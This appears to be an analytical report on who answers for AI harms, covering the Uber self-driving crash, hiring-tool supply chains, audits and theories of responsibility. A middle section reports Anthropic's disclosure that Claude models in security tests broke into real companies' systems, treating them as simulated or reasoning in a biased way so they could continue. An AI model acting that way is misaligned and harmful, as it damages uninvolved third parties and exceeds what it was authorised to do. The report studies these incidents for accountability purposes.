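| About 6 | Not yet detected | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane | |
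| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm sounds and software orders a gradual slowdown |
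| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Instead, it relied on how objects of that type usually move, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

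### Why the car did not brake

The car had two braking systems, and each failed to act for a different reason, although early press reports, such as Meyer (2019), said that its automatic braking had been switched off.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then waited one second before acting, to check that the danger was real and give the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her that this second had begun. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within those limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

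When the car detected the emergency, it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of 19.3² / (2 × 22), or about 8.5 metres per second squared. Police tests found that the car could manage about 9 on that road. It might therefore just have stopped in time if its brakes had taken full effect at once, which real brakes cannot do. Uber's limit of 7 ruled out stopping in time, but braking at that limit would still have slowed the car before it hit Herzberg.

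The Volvo also came with emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Uber set the car to switch this off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 slightly different versions of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's test with a dummy on a closed track gave similar results.

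### An operator who was both tester and safeguard

The software left emergencies to a human, so the trial's safety depended on the operator. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a mobile phone. She once looked there for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators used to record events, but its data showed no such use. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said in court that she had been looking at an Uber messaging app for employees while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The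 camera inside the car did not show the phone in the console, so the video alone does not show which account is right. If the lawyers were right, Uber's own way of communicating with its operators helped to distract her.

People are also bad at this job. The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring showing that people pay less attention to an automated system as it becomes more reliable. A prototype that rarely fails may therefore be harder to supervise than one that fails often. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

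Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A tablet made recording simpler, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it and had no colleague to notice if she stopped paying attention. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators.

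### What the company and the state did not check

Uber could have discovered that operators were using their phones, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

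Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, without experience in safety. The group's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for it. The software nevertheless had no rule to account for pedestrians who might intend to do this. The weak safety management may help to explain the omission, since nobody had the job of making sure that the design allowed for the hazard.

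Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside. Federal guidance called for developers to assess their own safety, but they did not have to submit the results, and the federal regulator did not evaluate the assessments it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but 20 months later other companies could still test there under the same rules.

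### The Board's causes and the criminal case

The NTSB named a single "probable cause" and several contributing factors. The legal consequences fell very differently.

| Whose conduct | The NTSB's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her | Charge of negligent homicide, then a guilty plea to endangerment |
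| Uber | Contributing: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and no adequate measures against inattention, all due to an inadequate safety culture | No criminal charge; a settlement with Herzberg's family |
| Herzberg | Contributing: she crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributing: insufficient oversight of testing | Recommendations from the NTSB |

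In March 2019, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county decided not to charge Uber. She had the case because the local county had taken part in a public safety campaign with the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) reported that she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and did not explain why. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. KTNV, a television station, reported that her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation.

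Prosecutors declined to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so Fox News was wrong to report that the decision came after the NTSB had identified Vasquez's inattention as the primary cause. The pilots' federation IFALPA objects to the word "causes" in accident reports because of mistakes like this.

The NTSB's evidence also doesn't clearly support a single main cause. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but the Volvo's own braking system, which had been switched off, also prevented it in 17 of 20 simulations. By the but-for test, the case for calling the switch-off a cause is similar to the case for Vasquez's distraction. The city may have contributed too. A decorative brick path in the central reservation looked like a walkway leading to the road, although signs prohibited crossing there. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash,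 but the NTSB did not list the path among the causes.

### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

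The criminal outcome fits this description. Vasquez, the person closest to the harm, was the only one convicted. The company was not charged, though it had designed the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator.

The part of Elish's idea about limited control fits less well. Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time by touching the brake, she knew the system's limits, and Uber had told her not to use a phone. The idea applies most clearly to operators who do their best with confusing controls or too little time. Someone who watches a television show for most of a trip is at fault even if her employer is too.

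But Vasquez's control of the car depended on more than having a brake pedal. Uber gave her a task that research had shown people do badly, took away the colleague who might have kept her alert, and did not warn her when the software held back the brakes. Other operators also used their phones, so the company could have expected her lapse. The concept therefore describes how the courts distributed punishment better than it describes what caused the crash. It also doesn't fit the NTSB's investigation, which focused mostly on the company.

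A case from the car industry may fit better. A cyber-security expert told Crabtree and colleagues about interviews with engineers who certify the safety of braking systems and would have to answer for them in court. One system had around 20 sensors that each used machine learning, but the engineers believed their vehicle contained no machine learning. This is one person's account, but engineers in that position could be blamed for machine learning they did not know was there.

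### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Unlike Uber, Anthropic did not know that it was testing in public. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that some of the company's tests had reached the public internet. Anthropic had started its investigation a week earlier, after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

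In the tests, a Claude model tried to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs such tests before release to learn how capable a model is, so it leaves out the safeguards that would normally block this behaviour. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but did not tell them which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed.

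Anthropic later found a fourth incident. They involved four models.

| Model | What happened | How the model described its targets in its written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Simulated |
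| Internal research model | It broke into a company's systems, then stopped | Simulated at first, later real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of records, including those of the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that incident in August, then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. When the company disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

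### Dividing the fault between set-up and model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning the main fault lay in the test set-up. It reasoned that the models had received false information and had understandably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It also listed checks that both companies could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live.

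Anthropic revised this verdict in September. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now described the models' behaviour as a second failure. It identified recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

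Researchers got most of the new evidence by restarting a model partway through the saved record of an incident, changing the information it had received, and observing what it did next. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 continued far less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm in its case.

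In July, Anthropic said that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers reran the model from that same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time, so the reassuring run that the public heard about was not typical.

Comparing models in the same set-up gives further evidence that the configuration was not solely at fault. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for another model, Sonnet 5. However, in every harmful run the model had correctly described some part of the simulated situation as fake. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would attack systems they recognised as real.

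The set-up and the model's behaviour were both necessary for the harm. Without the internet connection, no model could have reached anyone, and a model that stopped at the first sign of a real system would have done little harm even with the connection. *The Next Web*, however, argued in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the use of a single supplier made this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate model failures. The shared supplier explains how all four models reached the internet, but not why they behaved so differently once connected.

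### A decision during training

Anthropic also found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in 2% to 3% of its reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not consistently reinforce them. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so the model may have learned to treat unclear cases as simulations too.

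Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded it only for accepting failure without working around the obstacle. The second, trained without those tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

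To examine the effect of these tasks, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and trained it further on a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged 5.2 before this training and 2.8 after it. The released model averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that such training helps, but it does not measure the effect of Anthropic's decision to leave out the original set, which was smaller and less well developed.

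### What outside evaluators could establish

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the harm. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR's investigators may see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

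These terms are much broader than those of a typical outside review. At around the same time, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a company risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but they say it redacted nothing and its comments did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but cannot discover incidents the company has missed.

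Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

### European rules for real-world testing

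The European Union's AI Act generally exempts research and development from its rules, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets out how a provider may test a high-risk system on people before release. The article applies to systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit.

A vendor that wants to try an unfinished hiring screen on real applicants has to write a plan describing the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The national authority has to approve the plan, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The vendor must also register the test under a unique number and finish it within six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people have to oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious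 incident, the vendor has to report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time. They receive the test's registration number and a contact address, which a rejected applicant could use to begin an inquiry. Normally only authorities can view the registration itself. The provider is liable for damage under existing European and national law, so the Act identifies a responsible party but does not create a new right to compensation.

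The testing rules apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those duties apply, a vendor may have little reason to follow the testing procedure, because it can release the same hiring screen as a finished product without meeting them.

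The rules would not have covered either of the cases above, even if they had happened in Europe. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to separate legislation, and Article 60 does not apply to cybersecurity exercises that are supposed to stay inside a closed network. Requiring consent would not have protected Herzberg either, because a company cannot ask everyone who might cross a road to agree to a test, as it can with job applicants.

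### Whether field tests are easier to trace

Developers usually record far more data from a prototype than from a finished product, because they need it to improve the prototype. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber's equipment recorded all 39 minutes on public roads, including what the sensors detected and where the operator was looking. The NTSB also knew the exact software version, which the rest of Uber's Volvo fleet shared. Anthropic could still examine its January test in August, but a customer's conversation from January would normally have passed the 30-day limit that Ezell and colleagues described.

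Keeping a fixed version makes later experiments informative. Anthropic could restart the same models from the same point and change one piece of information at a time. In its best-known experiment, which was less precise, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then Uber had changed how the software predicted paths, kept track of objects and braked in emergencies, so the result shows that the new version would have prevented the crash, but not which change was responsible. Developers can avoid this problem and still improve a prototype if they keep a working copy of every version they test.

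The organisational part of a trace benefits less. Uber could tell investigators what its car had detected at each moment, but not how often supervisors had checked on operators, because it kept a record only when they found a violation. A written test plan could help by assigning each check to a person. If Uber had needed approval for a plan that covered pedestrians away from crosswalks, investigators could have seen who had considered the danger and what they had decided. But the Act's definition of a plan does not mention software versions, so a company could follow its plan and still be unable to reproduce the system that caused the harm.

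A plan is also less useful the less it matches the actual test. Anthropic and Irregular intended to run a closed exercise, but the harm came from a connection that neither knew about. The affected organisations had no plan to consult or registration number to quote. The two that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have started a trace themselves.

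## Dividing responsibility among many people and organisations

Anthropic's test models reached real companies because two firms misunderstood each other about a network connection. Many AI products combine the work of far more firms. Such a product can do harm even if every firm tested its own part and found nothing wrong.

### Three parts that each pass a test

A company's hiring system might use one supplier's parser to turn each résumé into a standard record and another supplier's ranking model to give each record a score. The company itself sets the cut-off score for an interview. Gauri Sharma and Maryam Molamohammadi argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that each of these parts can appear unbiased while the combination discriminates.

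Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally capable women apply for a job. The résumé parser ignores names and sex, and the details it extracts are equally accurate for both groups. But it leaves fields blank when a résumé includes part-time jobs or has an unusual layout, which happens with 10% of the men's résumés and 40% of the women's. The ranking model gives complete records scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. It scores every incomplete record close to 50, half of them slightly above and half slightly below.

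| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 900 | 600 |
| Incomplete records | 100 | 400 |
| Scores above 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Scores above 80 | 180 | 120 |

The parser's supplier checks the accuracy of the extracted details and finds no difference between men and women. The ranking model's supplier tests it at a default cut-off of 50, where half of each group passes. The employer wants to hold fewer interviews, so it raises the cut-off to 80 for everyone. Now 18% of the men and 12% of the women get an interview, so the women's rate is 67% of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

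The gap would disappear if the parser could read every résumé, if the ranking model prompted applicants for the missing details, or if the cut-off were 50. The parser, the ranking model and the cut-off are therefore all but-for causes of the same harm.

Suppliers may also aim for different kinds of fairness. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a parser that ignores protected characteristics, a ranking model that equalises selection rates, and a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule. Regulations often require fairness without defining it, so each firm can claim to comply.

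### What each party can see

In practice, control over hiring and knowledge of it are spread across many people and organisations, but US employment law has traditionally assumed that the employer controls the whole process. A lawsuit against the software vendor Workday has raised the question of whether vendors should be held responsible for discrimination too.

| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
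|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The design of its algorithm | How the tool performs for a particular employer, and applicants' race or sex |
| Employer | The choice of vendor, the settings and the cut-off | The vendor's training data and code |
| Auditor | Its own tests and conclusions | Proprietary systems and their training data |
| Regulator | Rules and penalties | The system itself, as opposed to documents about it |
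| Applicant | Complaints and requests for human review | The score, how the software calculated it, and sometimes that there was any software |

Job platforms may hold applicant data that an employer needs for an audit but have no duty to share it.

Sharma and Molamohammadi illustrate the consequences with a fictional employer that licenses a screening platform. Eighteen months into the contract, the vendor buys the company that developed the platform's matching model. The version in use differs from the one described in the original fairness documents. A recruiter then notices that the system is rejecting some groups disproportionately, but nobody can tell whether the problem began before the purchase. The vendor blames the employer's cut-offs, the employer blames the way the model weighs applicants' details, and neither can see the design choices behind the model. Although each party has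 met its own obligations, a repair would require changes by several of them, and they have no procedure for working together.

Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single actor could see enough of such a system to audit it, even if everyone cooperated. This may be true of finding the cause of a harm, but detecting the harm is easier. An employer can compare men's and women's interview rates without looking inside any of the parts. To find the cause, the firms could run the same résumés through the whole system repeatedly, replacing one part at a time. They would need the versions and settings from the day of the decision, so Sharma and Molamohammadi reasonably want vendors and employers to log both, along with any manual changes. Nobody has yet tested their proposals in practice.

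### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year by comparing their results across groups. Employers must publish the audit results and notify applicants. The law places no duties on vendors, although most employers rent their tools from them.

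For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices as job seekers would. Of the 391 employers they examined, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

This doesn't show that the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human decisions, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

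Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate. Selective publication is a likely reason for these surprisingly good results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The city's law does not prohibit biased results, but publishing them could help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for breaking the city's law, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more.

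Even an honest audit might miss the problem in the example above. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rules compare how often each group scores above the median. The median in the example is 50, so the audit would report a ratio of 1.00, although the employer's cut-off produces a ratio of 0.67. Employers may also pool their data with that of their vendor's other customers, which makes it harder to see the effect of any one employer's settings.

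Later evidence is no more encouraging. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 public audits they knew of up to November 2024. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits that found widespread under-reporting, including missing demographic data and unclear methods. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city agency had found one. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

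Better enforcement would produce more audits, but auditors cannot tell from an impact ratio which component caused a gap. An employer with a bad result would still need the vendor's help to find out, and the vendor can refuse by citing trade secrets.

### Beyond the next firm in the chain

Many AI products depend on services that other companies run and can change. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that a firm may know little about companies only one or two steps away in the supply chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". If a face-recognition service works badly for some groups, every application that uses it inherits the problem. The application's developer may notice odd results without being able to tell which company's work caused them.

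The companies involved can also vary from one use to the next. A program that detects a face in a video might send it to a second company's service to identify the person, and then to a third system that raises an alert. A video without a face would involve neither the second service nor the third system. Investigators may therefore have to find out which companies took part in a particular decision before asking what each one did. A small customer also has little power to demand records from a cloud provider with millions of other customers.

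Many participants could be involved. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map could help an investigator find likely suppliers, but it omits private deals.

System prompts create a similar problem within a single conversation. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe how a model's provider writes the basic instructions, then the companies that build on the model add their own. Each usually sees only its own instructions, and the user may see none.

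The researchers tested whether the position of information in these layers matters. They gave six commercial models from 2024 the same fact about a user's identity, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. In five of the six, how negatively the model described social groups depended more on the user's identity when the fact was in the system prompt. In one test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four patients for an organ transplant. The second and third patients switched places when the information that the user was Black was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. Newer models may behave differently, but a company that adds an instruction still cannot read the layers it is adding to. It can test the combined result, but that result may change if the provider later edits its own layer.

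Developers' limited view also affects what they think their job includes. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility. Some believed such work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. This is partly reasonable, since an engineer who writes a résumé parser cannot anticipate every employer's cut-off. But if the employer assumes the work belongs to its suppliers, nobody tests the whole system.

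### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He proposed judging officials individually by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and he did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse.

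Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing physical safeguards and poor testing all contributed, so no one person's mistake explained the accidents. Nissenbaum identified three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updates all four barriers for systems that learn from data. Cobbe and colleagues add that the people involved now often work for separate companies, each of which keeps control of its own component.

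*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic, listing nine kinds of condition under which AI accountability "cannot be achieved". These include untraceable causes and responsibility spread across suppliers. "Cannot" seems too strong as a general claim. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that people create AI supply chains and could design them differently. For example, a contract could name the firm that must test the assembled system and require the other firms to provide what that firm needs for the tests.

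Involving fewer organisations does not guarantee accountability either. *From Incidents to Insights* examines 962 incidents. In almost 45% of them, the same organisation had built and deployed the system, but these cases made up only 33% of the incidents for which the database recorded any response. The database relies on news reports, so the percentages may not hold more widely, but they suggest that companies can avoid answering for harms even when their identity is known. In one case involving two parties, a hospital's sepsis-prediction software made far more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model.

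### Whether learning machines leave a gap

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control how it will behave. Matthias argued that this justification fails when a machine keeps learning after its release, because its behaviour no longer follows from rules that anyone wrote. If nobody has enough control over the machine, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Society would have to give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

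Matthias's gap, in which nobody is responsible, could exist even if one person had built and operated the machine. In the problem of many hands, there may be several responsible people whom investigators cannot identify or rank.

Several philosophers deny that a responsibility gap has to exist. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that people decide how to assign responsibility for a new technology, and can refuse to accept the technology if nobody will be responsible for it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to adapt to new kinds of machine. Porter and colleagues hold that responsibility for an AI system must lead back to people and institutions unless we allow it to disappear, though someone who believes in the gap could reply that it does disappear.

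People can be responsible for harm a machine causes without being able to predict its every action. Although nobody could have known which women the hiring system above would reject, an employer could easily have foreseen that an untested combination of parts might treat women and men differently, and could have checked before using it.

Matthias's argument is more convincing when even a careful developer could not have foreseen the type of failure. Before Clarke and colleagues showed that poisoned examples can become dangerous when mixed with clean ones, a developer might have run every sensible test on both datasets and still released a model with a backdoor. It is hard to say anyone would have deserved blame. The law could still make the developer pay, so even a real gap in moral responsibility need not leave victims without compensation.

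### Conditions for each kind of responsibility

Arguments about gaps in responsibility are easier to settle once it is clear which kind of responsibility is supposed to be missing. Porter and colleagues set out conditions for causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. The table applies them to the supplier of the ranking model.

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | The ranking model's supplier |
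|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its action was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm | Yes, because a model that handled blank fields better would have prevented the gap |
| Role | It had a task or duty that came with its position | Depends on whether its job included testing the model with this parser |
| Legal (negligence) | It breached a duty of care, and this caused a harm that the duty covers | Depends on whether it owed a duty to the employer's applicants |
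| Moral | It was a cause, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result | Depends on what it knew about parsers and cut-offs |

An actor who is morally responsible in this sense deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care. A role can itself be unfair, so Porter and colleagues ask whether it is clear, suited to the situation, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, a recruiter cannot perform her role if her employer tells her to catch every unfair rejection but shows her only the applicants who passed.

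Porter and colleagues imagine a collision at sea to show how the four kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. A crewless ship loses contact with its operator on shore and switches to automatic control. Salt has covered its poorly maintained cameras, and the software fails to recognise another ship in time. Several sailors die. The operator had a duty to steer but could not send a signal, so is not morally responsible for failing to steer, though they might be for failing to warn the other crew. Proving who caused the software's error could be extremely complicated, so the families may prefer to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras. A court might then correctly find one firm liable while nobody examines a more serious fault elsewhere.

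### Degrees of responsibility

These conditions help to decide whether an actor was responsible, but not how much. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). For an actor whose conduct was a cause of the outcome,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this actor. An actor who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

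One example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before one more switch could reverse the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5 to begin with, *k* is 0 for each of the six voters on the winning side, and their degree of responsibility is 1.

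Suppose a hiring screen has three faults, each from a different firm and each enough to cause the same discrimination by itself. Correcting one firm's fault prevents the discrimination only if the other two have already been corrected, so *k* is 2 and each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

Now suppose the screen has a single fault, and the vendor, the auditor and the employer each fail to run a check that alone would have revealed the fault and prevented the harm. The outcome already depends on each of them, so *k* is 0 and each party's degree of responsibility is 1.

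| Situation | *k* | Degree for each actor | Total | Shapley share for each actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults, each sufficient for the harm | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Three failed checks, any one of which would have prevented it | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The numbers measure how close the outcome came to depending on each actor. They are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to one. Three people can each have had the power to prevent an entire harm, and the auditor's failure does not make the employer's any smaller. Even when every actor's contribution is similar, the total can differ from one, as in the unanimous election, where it is 11/6. Compensation payments do have to add up to the victim's loss, so dividing them requires a separate rule, such as the Shapley split, which gives each actor a third in both cases.

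An omission can have a degree of responsibility below 1. If the harm could have been avoided only by running all three checks, skipping any one of them would have been enough to cause it, and each omission's degree would fall to 1/3.

The measure can make each actor's responsibility uncomfortably small when many do wrong. If 100 firms each commit a fault that was enough on its own to cause the harm, each firm's degree of responsibility is only 1/100, even if all acted deliberately. A firm could then lower its degree by working with other careless firms. Courts avoid this when they hold every such actor liable.

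The result also depends on how the analyst counts faults. Suppose the vendor, the model company and the employer in Sharma and Molamohammadi's story each committed a fault that was enough to cause the harm, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If the vendor then buys the model company and an analyst treats their two faults as one, the employer's degree rises to 1/2, although it has done nothing different. These numbers are therefore most useful for comparing actors within a description of the events that everyone accepts.

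### What each actor could have known

A person can be fully responsible in this sense without deserving much blame. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations the actor considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probability. In their example, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows who. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

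The same calculation can give the firms behind the hiring system different degrees of blame. Suppose the ranking model's supplier thought there was a 5% chance that a customer would use a parser and a cut-off like those in the example. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 if that happened and 0 if it didn't, because then there would be no harm. Its degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If the employer knew about the blank fields and thought the same outcome was 90% likely, its degree of blame is 0.9.

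An actor's actual beliefs may be the wrong basis for assigning blame. If only those beliefs counted, a company could avoid blame by never testing its system. Wright and colleagues warn that New York employers already have a strong incentive to stay deliberately ignorant in this way, since an audit may produce evidence against them. Chockler and Halpern recognise the problem and suggest that what an actor should have known may matter more than what it did know.

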